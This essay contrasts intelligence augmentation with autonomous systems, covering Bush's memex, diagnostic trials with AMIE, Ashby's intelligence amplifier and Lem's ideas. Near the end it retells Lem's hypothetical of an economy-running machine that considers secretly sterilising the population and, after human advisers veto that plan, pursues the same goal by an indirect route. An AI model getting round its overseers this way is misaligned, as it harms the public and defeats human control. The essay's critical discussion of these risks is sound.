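# Intelligence augmentation as an alternative to autonomous superintelligence

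## What does it mean to amplify intelligence instead of automating it?

Intelligence augmentation means using machines to raise human intellectual ability while people keep setting the aims. Its central device is the intelligence amplifier, which lets people solve problems they could not solve unaided. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), introduced the phrase in 1956, and the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem later adopted it.

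People usually present augmentation as the alternative to building autonomous systems, which carry out a task and choose their own steps without a person deciding along the way. The extreme case is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. A machine can be autonomous without being close to superintelligent, though people often conflate the two. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for retinal damage, with no specialist checking its readings. The program can do nothing else, but it identified 87.2% of the people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not.

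Medical diagnosis is a good example of the difference between amplifying intelligence and automating it, because doctors have made diagnoses with passive tools and with machines that propose answers, and machines have made diagnoses by themselves.

### A machine that extends memory

One early design leaves nearly all the thinking to the person. Vannevar Bush had coordinated some six thousand American scientists during the Second World War, and as it ended he worried that researchers were publishing far more than anyone could find again. *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) gives the example of Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity were lost for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to build on it.

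Bush's remedy was the memex, which he proposed on paper as a desk with slanting screens, a keyboard and some levers. It would hold all its owner's books, records and letters on microfilm, as an "enlarged intimate supplement to his memory". The interesting part was the indexing. A library files an item in one place, so the reader has to work down to it from class to subclass, but Bush thought the mind jumps from one item to the next by association. The memex would therefore let its owner link two items by displaying them side by side and tapping a key, and then call up either one from the other. A chain of these links made a "trail", which the owner could name, annotate, replay years later or copy for a friend.

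One of Bush's imagined users is a physician puzzled by a patient's reactions. The physician returns to a trail made while studying an earlier, similar case and runs through comparable case histories, consulting the standard works on anatomy along the way. The physician uses the desk to retrieve these records but still makes the diagnosis. People also make the links between records, whether the desk's owner, a friend, or one of the professional "trail blazers" Bush expected to do this for a living.

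Bush wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute", but he was happy to give machines repetitive thought, and he counted a great deal as repetitive. He argued that once a person has selected the data and the procedure, everything after that is suitable work for a machine. He even expected relay circuits to draw conclusions from premises by formal logic as reliably as an adding machine adds. He left the choosing to people, but a machine that proposes diagnoses does some of that too.

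### One diagnosis, done three ways

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians working with a large language model, clinicians working without one, and the model working alone on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of the 20 participating clinicians were assigned to each case. Each first wrote an unaided differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that might explain the patient's illness. One then revised their list using search engines and medical reference works. The other could use the same resources and also question AMIE, a large language model (a program trained on text that answers in ordinary prose) tuned for diagnosis. AMIE also produced its own lists from the text of each case.

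| Who drew up the list | Right diagnosis in the top ten | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Clinicians with search and reference works | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Clinicians with AMIE available as well | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

The clinicians with search engines are the modern counterpart of Bush's physician. A search engine is less passive than a memex because it ranks what it finds, but the doctor still has to work out which disease the patient has. AMIE is an intelligence amplifier in a fuller sense because it suggests possible diseases. It helped clinicians more than search did on the top-ten measure, but hardly any more with naming the right disease first.

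Coupling is a connection in which person and machine each continually affect what the other does. A textbook and its reader are not coupled, because nothing the reader does changes the page. Clinicians using AMIE were loosely coupled to it. They typed a median of two questions per case, averaging about nine words, and received answers averaging nearly 240 words. J. C. R. Licklider, the American psychologist who in 1960 called for a "symbiosis" of people and computers, envisioned much closer coupling.

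AMIE working alone is the closest of the four to an autonomous system, but its task was narrow. Someone else had already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the findings, and gathering that information is a large part of real diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues also warn that skill at these published puzzles does not reflect a physician's wider competence. The clinicians had one advantage in the comparison, because they saw the images and tables while the model got only the main text. The model is also old by now, because the team ran the experiment when GPT-4 was the state of the art.

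### Three measures

Three scores are enough to describe how well such an arrangement works: the person's score alone (*P*), the machine's score alone (*M*), and their score together (*T*).

- **Gain over the person alone** is *T* − *P*: how much better a person with a machine does than the same person without it.
- **Gain over the machine alone** is *T* − *M*: how much better a person with a machine does than the machine without the person.
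- **Retained skill** is what the person can still do after someone takes the machine away. To find it, an experimenter has to measure *P* again later.

In the top-ten column above, clinicians with AMIE gained 18.2 percentage points over clinicians alone and fell 7.3 points short of AMIE alone. The same system on the same cases looks like a success by one measure and a failure by the other. Subtracting the gain over the machine from the gain over the person cancels the team's score, *T*, and leaves *M* − *P*, the machine's lead over the person (here 25.5 points). The gap between the two gains therefore widens as the machine improves relative to the person, however well or badly the pair works together.

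The totals also imply that in at least about twenty cases, AMIE's own list contained the right diagnosis and the assisted clinician's did not. The clinician may never have asked AMIE a question that brought up the diagnosis, or may have seen it and rejected it, but the totals don't show which.

A person using a machine can do much better than they would alone without contributing anything. A doctor who copies a more accurate machine, for example, gains the full *M* − *P*. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that it is then hard to see why a person should take part at all, unless law or ethics requires it. Outperforming the machine alone is a harder test, because the person has to add something the machine lacked.

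Other diagnostic experiments had quite different results. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. According to Sánchez, the model alone scored 92%, well above the physicians who used it. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the model-only comparison was exploratory, so the 92% needs some caution. In the trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o put the right disease first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those with traditional resources only, and they also did better than the model alone.

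*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest attempt at an average, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 on many tasks besides medicine. In the paper's terms, "human augmentation" is a gain over the person alone, and "synergy" is a result that beats both the person alone and the machine alone. The pairs showed augmentation but no synergy on average, doing about 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone and about 0.23 worse than whichever partner was better alone. These are averages over particular pairings, and people can learn when to distrust a machine. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same body of studies, found tentative evidence that synergy was higher where experimenters told participants how their decisions had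 turned out.

When a person working with AI scores lower than the AI alone, that settles the case for automation only if the score measures everything that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the gain over the person alone is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI system does not share human values. On that view, the 7.3 points of accuracy lost in the AMIE experiment are what we give up by having a doctor decide. Supporters of augmentation can think that loss is worth accepting, but they should know how large it is.

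Neither gain measures retained skill, since experimenters compute both while the person still has the machine. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. In one randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, such software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%, a large gain over the person alone. Yet in a separate before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% once they had been using it routinely. If both results hold generally, the software helps doctors find more adenomas while they use it but makes them less able to find adenomas without it. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes of the decline, such as a change in the patients.

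Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the team withdrew it. The less experienced doctors found at least one sizeable growth in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. The difference between the before and after figures nearly disappeared once the team's statistical model accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found no loss or gain of skill, but they could have missed a modest loss because the group was small and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase.

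### IA and AI

All of these machines sit outside the body and reach a person through the eyes, ears and hands. Brain implants would exchange signals directly with the nervous system, a possibility Bush raised at the end of his article when he wondered about intercepting the currents in a typist's nerves. Biological change, through drugs or genetic alteration, would improve the brain's own abilities.

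The usual label for all these routes is "IA", for intelligence amplification, and part of its appeal is that it reverses "AI". The term caught on through Ashby's phrase. Hao Wang, a logician who worked on early theorem-proving programs, explicitly proposed related ideas as an alternative to artificial intelligence, and Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the general idea into plans for working with computers. The case for IA over AI was partly that it was more feasible, since an amplifier only has to support a human mind that already works, while an artificial mind has to be built from scratch. Supporters could also cite a long run of successes, from the abacus and writing to the Internet, though this record is less reassuring than it sounds because most of those tools didn't propose answers to their users.

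The two labels also obscure a disagreement among supporters of IA over whether the computer is like a colleague or is part of a system that the person controls. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the first view to Licklider and the second to Engelbart. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose work Tong also reviews, sides with Engelbart and rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still decides on the picture.

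The camera is an easy case, however, because it automates decisions that people don't care about making themselves. In diagnosis, the automated part can be the decision people do care about. AMIE helps doctors because it can produce plausible diagnoses, but it can also produce them without a doctor. Bush didn't face this problem because a memex, a desk full of microfilm, does nothing without its owner. If an amplifier must itself be intelligent, it is unclear whether it is still an alternative to an autonomous system or the same machine working alongside a person.

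## How did Ashby propose to build an intelligence amplifier?

Ashby, a psychiatrist by profession, wanted a machine that did the choosing, which Bush's memex would have left to its owner. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956), he argued that people of average ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect, and that they could start immediately. He was thinking mainly of social and economic problems, because he believed people had built a civilization they no longer understood.

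Ashby did not expect help from cleverer people. Intelligence tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so human intellect looked to him as limited as human muscle. Steam power eventually transformed engineering, rather than the breeding of stronger slaves, which the Romans might have tried. Ashby reckoned that a workman of the 1950s had a thousand horsepower available, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. Multiplying an IQ by 10,000 doesn't mean much, because IQ scores rank people against one another, but Ashby based his design on the comparison with engines.

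### Solving a problem as selection

Ashby declined to discuss what intelligence really is and instead asked where answers to people's problems could be found. He replied that they are everywhere, because any random sequence contains all of them if it is long enough. For example, the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so roughly 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby treated the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as binary digits and calculated that the equation appears in every cubic centimetre of air more than a hundred thousand times a second.

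The air emits the false equation cos²x + sin²x = 2 as often as the true one, cos²x + sin²x = 1. So does a child doodling symbols, though with some mathematical training the child writes fewer false equations. Ashby concluded that people should admire geniuses for rejecting bad ideas rather than for producing new ones, because that ability is rare, while a kaleidoscope or the entrails of a sheep can supply any number of new ideas.

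Ashby called this ability "selection", meaning picking the right answer from a set of possible ones, and he measured it in bits. Choosing one of *N* equally likely options is log₂ *N* bits of selection, so choosing between two is one bit. For example, a child naming a hidden toy in an intelligence test has to select one word from all possible words, and a government trying to feed a growing population has to select one set of arrangements from all the possible ones.

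Almost any achievement can be described as selection, which is a reason for some suspicion. The description specifies how much a solver has to exclude, but not how to exclude it. Generating candidates is also easy only when there are few of them. A proof just 100 symbols long is one of about 10¹⁷⁰ possible strings. If every collision between molecules in the atmosphere generated a random string for the lifetime of the universe, there would still be practically no chance of producing that proof. A source that produces good candidates early has already done part of the selection.

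### How a machine can outdo its designer

Ashby used an analogy with engines to answer the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer can. One stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running, yet medieval engineers, who knew the lever, the cog and the pulley, could have argued just as plausibly that no machine would ever put out more work than a man put in. The stoker's effort moves the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal drives the wheels. Energy is conserved at both stages, but the two amounts of energy are largely independent, so a small effort at the first stage can release a large amount of power at the second.

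Selection can work in two stages as well. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. A firm's directors appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the rest of the staff. Ashby quantified a third case, in which he needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and chooses Green. This is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Both have selected Green, but the secretary selected from a much larger set, so Ashby's 1-bit selection has produced a 15.6-bit one.

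The extra 14.6 bits come from the directory, which somebody had to compile. A few years later, in *What is an intelligent machine?* (Ashby, 1961), Ashby stated the general limit that people and computers can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. An amplifier therefore needs a source of information besides its designer, just as a steam engine needs fuel as well as a stoker.

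Experience can be that source. Ashby had already taken up the objection in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (Ashby, 1952). Roger Conant, who edited a 1981 collection of Ashby's papers, summarizes the answer in his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. A machine can eventually show more design than its designer put into it, provided it can use information from its own experience. One traditional argument for God's existence assumes that this is self-evidently impossible. Conant adds that the true designer of such a machine is the combination of its builder and the environment that supplied its information.

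Krippendorff's dictionary entry on Ashby's idea, *Intelligence Amplification*, uses chess to show the difference. If the programmer lists every good move, the program can be no better than the programmer. If the program works out more alternatives than the programmer could, and keeps an improving record of successes and failures, it can become better. Conant reported that computers already outplayed their programmers and that, while he was editing the book, one had beaten the world backgammon champion.

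So the general objection fails, but games are a favourable case for Ashby's reply because a program can play thousands of them and find out who won each. An economic policy may take years to show its effects, and nobody can replay those years with a different policy.

### Selection by equilibrium

Ashby still needed a way for a machine to find an answer that nobody had given it. He proposed coupling two systems. One, *X*, has the problem, and could be an economy, for example. The other, *S*, is the solver that people build. Channel *G* carries information from *X* to *S*, and channel *U* carries the effects of *S* back to *X*.

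A resting state is one in which a system can stay permanently. The coupled pair can rest only if *X* and *S* are each at rest under the conditions the other provides. Ashby described this as each part having a veto over the resting states proposed by the other. The designer puts the veto to use in four steps:

1. The designer states the wanted condition, which Ashby labelled η (eta). In his example, fewer than 100,000 people are unemployed, there are fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and every family has more than £500 a year.
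2. The designer builds *S* so that it can rest only when *G* reports that η has occurred in *X*.
3. The designer connects *S* to a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube. As long as η is absent, *S* sends random disturbances along *U*, and these rearrange *X*.
4. When η occurs, *S* blocks the noise and leaves *X* as it is.

*S* keeps disturbing any arrangement that lacks η, so only an arrangement that has η can last. The designer does not need to know that arrangement in advance. Without the noisy tube, a critic could say that the designer had built all the trials into *S* and so had supplied the answers.

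Ashby noted that Darwinian evolution has the same form. He also compared the method to raising ore from a mine. The engineer ties the ore to a process that would go from one state to another anyway, so that the process must lift the ore as it runs. In the amplifier, this process is the movement of the coupled systems towards equilibrium.

He then stated the principle as a theorem. Let ξ be the state of *X* and σ the state of *S*. A test *g* gives γ₁ if the state of *X* lacks the wanted condition and γ₂ if it has it. Time advances in steps. At each step the state of *X* changes in a way that depends on σ, and σ changes to *s*(*g*(ξ), *v*, σ), where *v* is the random input. The designer builds *S* so that, for every σ and every *v*:

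- *s*(γ₁, *v*, σ) ≠ σ, so *S* always changes when the condition is absent;
- *s*(γ₂, *v*, σ) = σ, so *S* never changes when the condition is present.

The theorem is that if the states of *X* have a limit ξ*, then *g*(ξ*) = γ₂. This means that if *X* settles, it settles in a state that meets the wanted condition. The reason is that σ has stopped changing once the whole system is at rest, and σ can stop changing only if the test gives γ₂.

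The theorem does not show that *X* will ever settle. If each random trial has the same chance *p* of producing an acceptable arrangement, the search is certain to succeed eventually, but it takes 1/*p* trials on average, which may be longer than anyone can wait. Ashby relied on a general tendency of systems to reach equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi, who admires Ashby, writes in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* overstates this tendency, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their possible states without settling.

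The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that *X* and *S* have both come to rest, while the theorem mentions only *X*. If *X* is an economy that collapses into a state *S* cannot change, then *X* has settled, but the test still gives γ₁ and *S* keeps making changes forever with no effect. The guarantee holds only if *S* can always move *X* out of a bad state. That is a reasonable assumption about a machine's settings, but a society can suffer irreversible damage.

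### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a small machine that worked on this principle, the homeostat. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another through complex feedback, and four needles that showed the result. The goal was for all four needles to be stable at their central positions. A bystander could set the connections however they liked. If the needles did not then settle in the centre, the machine kept changing the conditions inside the boxes, taking new values from a table of random numbers, until the needles were stable there. There were about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which of them would succeed.

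Picking one combination out of 300,000 is an 18.2-bit selection, but the homeostat's selection was smaller because more than one combination could steady the needles. According to the introduction in Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), anything new in the machine's behaviour came purely from the random resetting, not from an innate tendency to change itself. The homeostat is good evidence that selection by equilibrium can work, but because it had only 300,000 combinations to try, it provides little evidence about whether the method can cope with a problem the size of an economy.

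### How long the search would take

Ashby devoted the second half of his paper to the objection that the search would never finish. If a solution has *n* components and each can take *k* values, there are *k*ⁿ combinations, a number that grows exponentially with *n*.

Ashby's first illustration was a chess player who wants to look two moves ahead for both sides, when each side has ten men and each man has about six moves. He counted 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step and therefore 6⁴⁰ in all, which would take a machine checking a million a second about 4 × 10¹⁷ years. Ashby called the estimate crude, and it is far too high because it lets all ten men move at once. A chess player moves one man at a time, so there are about 60 possible moves at each step and 60⁴, or 13 million, possibilities in all, which the machine could check in 13 seconds.

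The slip illustrates Ashby's main remedy well. He called it selection by components. If the solver can find the right value for each component independently, it needs at most *k* trials per component, or *kn* in total, instead of *k*ⁿ. His example was a problem with 1,000 components (*n*) and 100 possible values for each (*k*).

| How the solver searches | Steps needed | Time at one step a second |
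|---|---|---|
| Tries every combination | 100¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years |
| Finds each component separately | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | a little over a day |
| Halves the possibilities at each step | log₂ 10²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 6,644 | under two hours |

Trying every combination would take too long even with faster equipment. A device that tested a million combinations every microsecond would still need about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years.

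Ashby imagined one agent selecting an object from *N* on instructions from another. If the instructor accepts or rejects one object at a time, nearly every answer is "reject" and rules out a single object. The instructor does better to divide the remaining objects into two equal groups and say which contains the right one. Each answer then carries a full bit, and log₂ *N* answers are enough, which is also the number of binary digits needed to write the solution down. This is the lower bound, and Ashby found it reassuringly low. But to select an economy this way, the instructor would have to look at half of all possible economies and know whether the right one is among them, and an instructor who could do that would hardly need an amplifier.

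Real problems fall somewhere between the extremes, and Ashby gave several reasons for expecting the search to be manageable. One is that the solver can search a model instead of the real thing. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. A model saves time only if translating the problem into it, searching it and translating the answer back together take less time than searching the world directly. In Ashby's basic design, *X* is the real economy, so people have to live through every failed trial as an actual policy. Testing policies in a model would avoid this, but the results would be reliable only to the extent that the model resembles the economy.

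The search also shrinks when the components constrain one another. Four separate chair legs can move in 24 independent ways, but only six once they are joined. Each equation that holds among the components can likewise remove one of them from the search. Continuity is another constraint. If a small change in the settings makes only a small change in the result, the solver can sample the possibilities and move towards the best one. Aircraft designers can work this way except near certain critical speeds, where the relations become discontinuous. Such discontinuities are common in chess, where moving a rook one square can transform a position, so Ashby thought the game a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

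Past experience can also shorten the search. Ashby drew a grid of 144 squares, of which 40 counted as solutions. If the solutions are scattered at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials to find one, but only about 2.4 if the searcher knows from experience that they fall in a certain pattern. Experience doesn't help when there is no pattern. An entry in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1953) makes the same point about the brain, stating that the cortex can do no better than search at random if the environment has no constraint.

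Knowing the pattern on the grid cuts the search by only a third, while finding components separately cuts 10²⁰⁰⁰ steps to 100,000. Ashby's case for tackling very large problems therefore depends mainly on whether they can be split into parts.

Ashby described the splitting mathematically. If each variable of the economy changes at a rate d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), the derivative ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ measures how much variable *j* affects the rate of change of variable *i*. Suppose the variables can be sorted into two groups, *P* and *Q*, so that all the derivatives measuring the effect of *Q* on *P* are zero. Then *P* runs independently of *Q*, and a solver can deal with *P* on its own. He called such a system reducible. If *P* has no effect on *Q* either, the two are separate problems. He added that while a variable stays constant, changes in the others have no effect on it, so even a connected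 system can temporarily split into easier problems.

Ashby believed variables of this kind were common in social and economic systems, but admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. His best support was an analogy with electrical switching. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had calculated how many elements each relay would have to operate for a network to carry out every possible function of *n* variables, and the number was absurdly high. Relays were still practical because the functions engineers want tend to break up into simpler groups.

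Nobody chose how the parts of an economy affect one another, though, whereas engineers choose the functions they want from a circuit. Ashby's list of things to be decided included the ratio of coal to oil production, investment in heavy industry and the wage gap between skilled and unskilled workers. These don't look separable, since building more steelworks changes the demand for both coal and skilled labour. Even if the economy did split up, the machine in the theorem could not use this, because its test *g* gives a single result for the whole state. To set the components one at a time, the solver needs a separate result for each, so somebody has to know how to divide up the goal.

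### What the design leaves to people

The people who use Ashby's machine have to say what they want in a form that a test can detect. John McCarthy, who edited the volume containing Ashby's paper with Shannon, made this requirement explicit in his own contribution, *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (McCarthy, 1956). He called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions that confirms a correct one in a finite number of steps.

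Ashby's test of three economic figures leaves out a great deal. A government could meet the unemployment figure by conscripting everyone without a job, and the machine would settle on that arrangement as readily as on any other. A government could also meet the crime figure by no longer recording violent crimes. The theorem guarantees only that the test will give the right reading, so people get what they want only if they have thought of everything that matters and can measure it reliably.

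They also have to fill in most of the engineering. Di Paolo (2006), lecturing on Ashby's theory of the brain, called its framework abstract and noted that Ashby had left out many details, but still considered it relevant. Ashby's proposal for the amplifier is also abstract and leaves out many details. He conceded that building a solver for the economy would be a formidable task and discussed only the principles. He did not say how *S* would measure an economy or what powers it would have to change one.

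After that, people have nothing left to do. Ashby wrote that *S* works "without further reference to the designer", and that once it is coupled to *X* the process is automatic. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news report on the paper, compared the machine to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the driver's muscle power. But the driver steers all the time, whereas Ashby's user sets a target and waits while the machine picks each step. That makes the machine an autonomous system. Ashby also placed the added intelligence in the machine, describing a system whose selectivity, and therefore intelligence, exceeds its designer's.

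A doctor using AMIE can read a suggested diagnosis and reject it. Ashby's design has no such step, but people could add one by running the search in a model and inspecting the result before applying it. Inspection works well when the answer is a planet's position, because an astronomer can check it with a telescope. It would work less well for a thousand economic settings found by trial and error, because the machine would give no reasons for them. Lem later wrote about relying on such a machine without understanding how it reaches its results.

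## What did Lem add to the idea?

Lem took up the intelligence amplifier in *Summa Technologiae* (1964; English translation by Joanna Zylinska, 2013) because he expected the world to run out of scientists. Most readers know him for science fiction such as *Solaris*, but *Summa* is a book-length essay on where technology might lead. In its fourth chapter, "Intelectronics", which deals with thinking machines, Lem adopted Ashby's goal and asked what would happen to people who relied on a machine that none of them understood.

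### A shortage of scientists

Lem pictured science as a channel that carries information from the world to civilization. Each new scientist widens the channel a little but also turns up new problems, which call for more scientists. By his figures, the number of scientists was doubling every ten years, while the number of discoveries doubled only every thirty. Over thirty years, eight times as many scientists would make twice as many discoveries. Eventually there would be nobody left to recruit. Lem called this limit the "megabyte bomb" and estimated that it was thirty to seventy years away.

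Lem's date is doubtful. He thought that at the pace at the time, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. That would require about 3% of the world's people to have been scientists already in 1964, because fifty years allows only five doublings, a factor of 32. But such growth must stop eventually, and then somebody has to decide which research to abandon.

Lem doubted that anyone could choose well which research to pursue, because useful technologies had so often come from research with no practical aim. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, in which people who buy only half the tickets may win nothing. But they would almost certainly win about five hundred prizes. His worry about missing out makes more sense for a single discovery like penicillin, which a civilization either makes or misses.

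Lem described what came next as a game against Nature. A civilization loses if it has to give up whole fields of research, draws if it shuts itself inside an artificial world, and can win only with a channel of unlimited capacity. He thought an army of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number cannot grow forever either. Many cyberneticists hoped instead for ever more powerful intelligence amplifiers, which Lem expected to start as the scientists' allies and soon surpass them. He put more hope in the far more speculative idea of growing knowledge without any brain, roughly as evolution builds up information in genes.

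Lem wanted an intelligence amplifier because he expected there to be too few people to do the work, whereas Ashby wanted one to help people who no longer understood the society they lived in. Lem's amplifier would do the work of missing people, which makes it closer to a substitute than an aid.

### Building what nobody can design

Lem credited the intelligence amplifier to Ashby and gave it an IQ of 10,000. He multiplied an average person's IQ of about 100 by 100, assuming a machine a hundred times as powerful as its operator. Ashby had assumed a more powerful machine and arrived at a million. Neither number means much, but Lem's comparison with ordinary machines is useful. He wrote that a person regulates a car, a crane or a digger but doesn't power it. An intelligence amplifier would have to take over some of the regulating too, since that is the intellectual part of the work, which makes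 the person's role less clear.

The designer of an amplifier has to build something cleverer than himself. Lem compared this to lifting oneself off the ground by the hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet. He thought the designer would fail if he wrote the machine's programme in the usual way, because the programme would already limit its intelligence. That claim is too strong because, as Ashby pointed out, a machine can learn from experience. Lem proposed that the designer treat the machine as a black box, using its output without needing to know how it works.

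To show that people can build with parts they do not understand, Lem described an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled creatures that swim by beating tiny hairs. Experimenters had added powdered iron to the water, and the ciliates swallowed some of it with their food. A magnetic field outside the tank influenced how they moved. With the field as input and the movement as output, the experimenters had a working system, although they could not have drawn the plan of a single ciliate. Lem also suggested running a current through chemical solutions, where substances settle out and change how well the liquid conducts. He admitted that such trials had produced no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disliked the whole approach.

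The aquarium shows only that a system of this kind can have inputs and outputs. An intelligence amplifier must also give correct answers, and Lem could not say what anyone would use the ciliates for.

Lem's other example is closer to how he wanted the amplifier to work. An orthodox engineer who wants to jump a ditch would first measure the local gravity and the strength of his muscles, then work out the mechanics of his body and the control processes in his cerebellum. Lem's unorthodox engineer simply jumps, and solves the problem if he lands on the other side. His brain has done the equivalent of the mathematics, but he could not write it down, because different parts of the brain deal with symbols. Lem wanted the amplifier to turn a problem into an answer as the jumper's nerves do, without formulating anything in between.

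The jumper, however, finds out immediately whether he has succeeded, and if he fails, he only gets wet feet. He also inherited a nervous system that had been tested over a very long evolution. Lem acknowledged that an artificial evolution might also take a long time, perhaps hundreds of thousands of years, and that he did not know how anyone would begin it. He could only recommend looking for suitable regulators everywhere, including in living cells and solid materials.

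Lem observed that society as a whole still understood all its machines, although no single person did. A passenger in a lift may know nothing about the motor, but somebody does. Nobody would understand a large enough black box. This did not trouble him at first, because we all already use a brain whose workings we do not know. He retold the story of a centipede that tried to explain how it knew which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth, could not, and starved because it could no longer walk. But unlike a brain, which belongs to the person who depends on it, a machine that runs a factory or an economy also affects people who never chose to use it.

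### Artificial people and the revolt of the machines

Lem thought that engineers would one day be able to copy a living brain but that none would do it. He compared the artificial human to the alchemists' gold. Physicists can now turn mercury into gold, but they don't bother, because nuclear energy is far more valuable. Some of his contemporaries tried to defend human superiority by proving that machines could never think. Lem considered this a waste of effort, since nobody intended to replace people throughout civilization.

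Lem also dismissed the idea of a revolt of the machines as an old satanic myth. He thought people who feared one were attributing human motives to machines. He allowed that a sufficiently complex machine might develop a personality, but he expected it to differ from a human personality as much as a fusion cell differs from a human body.

Lem's argument that machines won't revolt is stronger than his argument that people won't build artificial people. The second depends on a guess about what anyone would want to build, and companies have since found many customers for programs that talk like a person. But a machine that doesn't hate people can still be dangerous, as Lem went on to show.

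### The steel mill

Stafford Beer, a British management scientist, had proposed a "homeostatic corporation". Lem used "homeostat", Ashby's name for his four-box machine, to mean any system that keeps itself in balance. Beer's example was a steel mill with a "brain". If the supply of workers, ore or coal failed, or demand for steel changed, the brain would reorganize the mill until it was stable again.

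Beer had modelled the mill on a living organism, whose only standard of value is its own survival. Some experts who saw the model said it lacked "religion". Lem illustrated what they might have meant with several questions. An animal eats other animals to stay alive, so may the mill devour its competitors? Should it aim for output or profit? If the world stops needing steel, should the mill's brain turn it into a plastics factory, and why plastics rather than something else?

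Beer replied that a board of private owners would sit above the brain and make the general decisions, and the brain would only carry them out. Lem thought this avoided the problem. If the owners ask only for an efficient mill, the brain may find that the most efficient arrangement involves dismissing workers or cutting their pay. The brain would then be deciding who is harmed in pursuit of the owners' goal.

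If the machine running the mill has to consult a manager whenever it might hurt someone, the mill no longer regulates itself. Without that check, the machine will affect people in ways its makers never considered. Lem imagined competing mills run by different brains, one of which did its task so well that it bankrupted all its rivals and brought down the national economy.

The manager cannot solve this by asking the machine whether a plan will do harm. The kind of regulator Lem had in mind responds to prices, costs and demand, and cannot distinguish harm from any other change. Even its designer does not know its internal states. Writing labour law into the programme would protect the workforce, but it might shift the damage to rival firms or to steelmakers abroad. Lem pointed out that a regulator that also took account of workers and competitors would be a different machine and a less efficient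 producer. Owners under pressure from competition would therefore have a reason to prefer one that ignored them.

Lem conceded that human managers often don't know the distant consequences of their decisions either. His dilemma is also less strict than he made it look, because a manager could review dismissals and leave the coal orders to the machine. That works as long as people can recognize harmful decisions, but Lem's next example is a decision that looks harmless.

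### How a machine could lower the birth rate

A government might try to control the mills by putting another black box above them, programmed to enforce labour law, fair competition and full employment. Lem discussed this under the heading "electrocracy". The machine would learn from its mistakes, so it might first put the country through a series of terrible crises.

Suppose the machine eventually achieves a stable economy with a high standard of living, which population growth then threatens. The machine also receives data on an otherwise harmless chemical that reduces the number of days on which a woman can conceive from over a hundred a year to a few. Putting the chemical in the water supply would keep the economy stable, but only if it were done secretly, because people who knew would drink from wells and rivers.

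Lem gave his imaginary society two protections against this. The machine has to announce every change it intends to make, and a board of human advisers can pull an emergency brake. They would obviously stop it from treating the water. But the machine's target stays the same, so it tries something else. It might encourage later marriages, or make small families better off. If those measures fail, it could arrive at the same result by a longer route:

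1. A new medicine prevents tooth decay. It also causes a genetic mutation, which does nothing on its own.
2. Many men already take a remedy for baldness that causes a different mutation. People who inherit both mutations are less fertile.
3. The machine detects that population growth falls as the use of the tooth medicine rises, and it reports this to the advisers.
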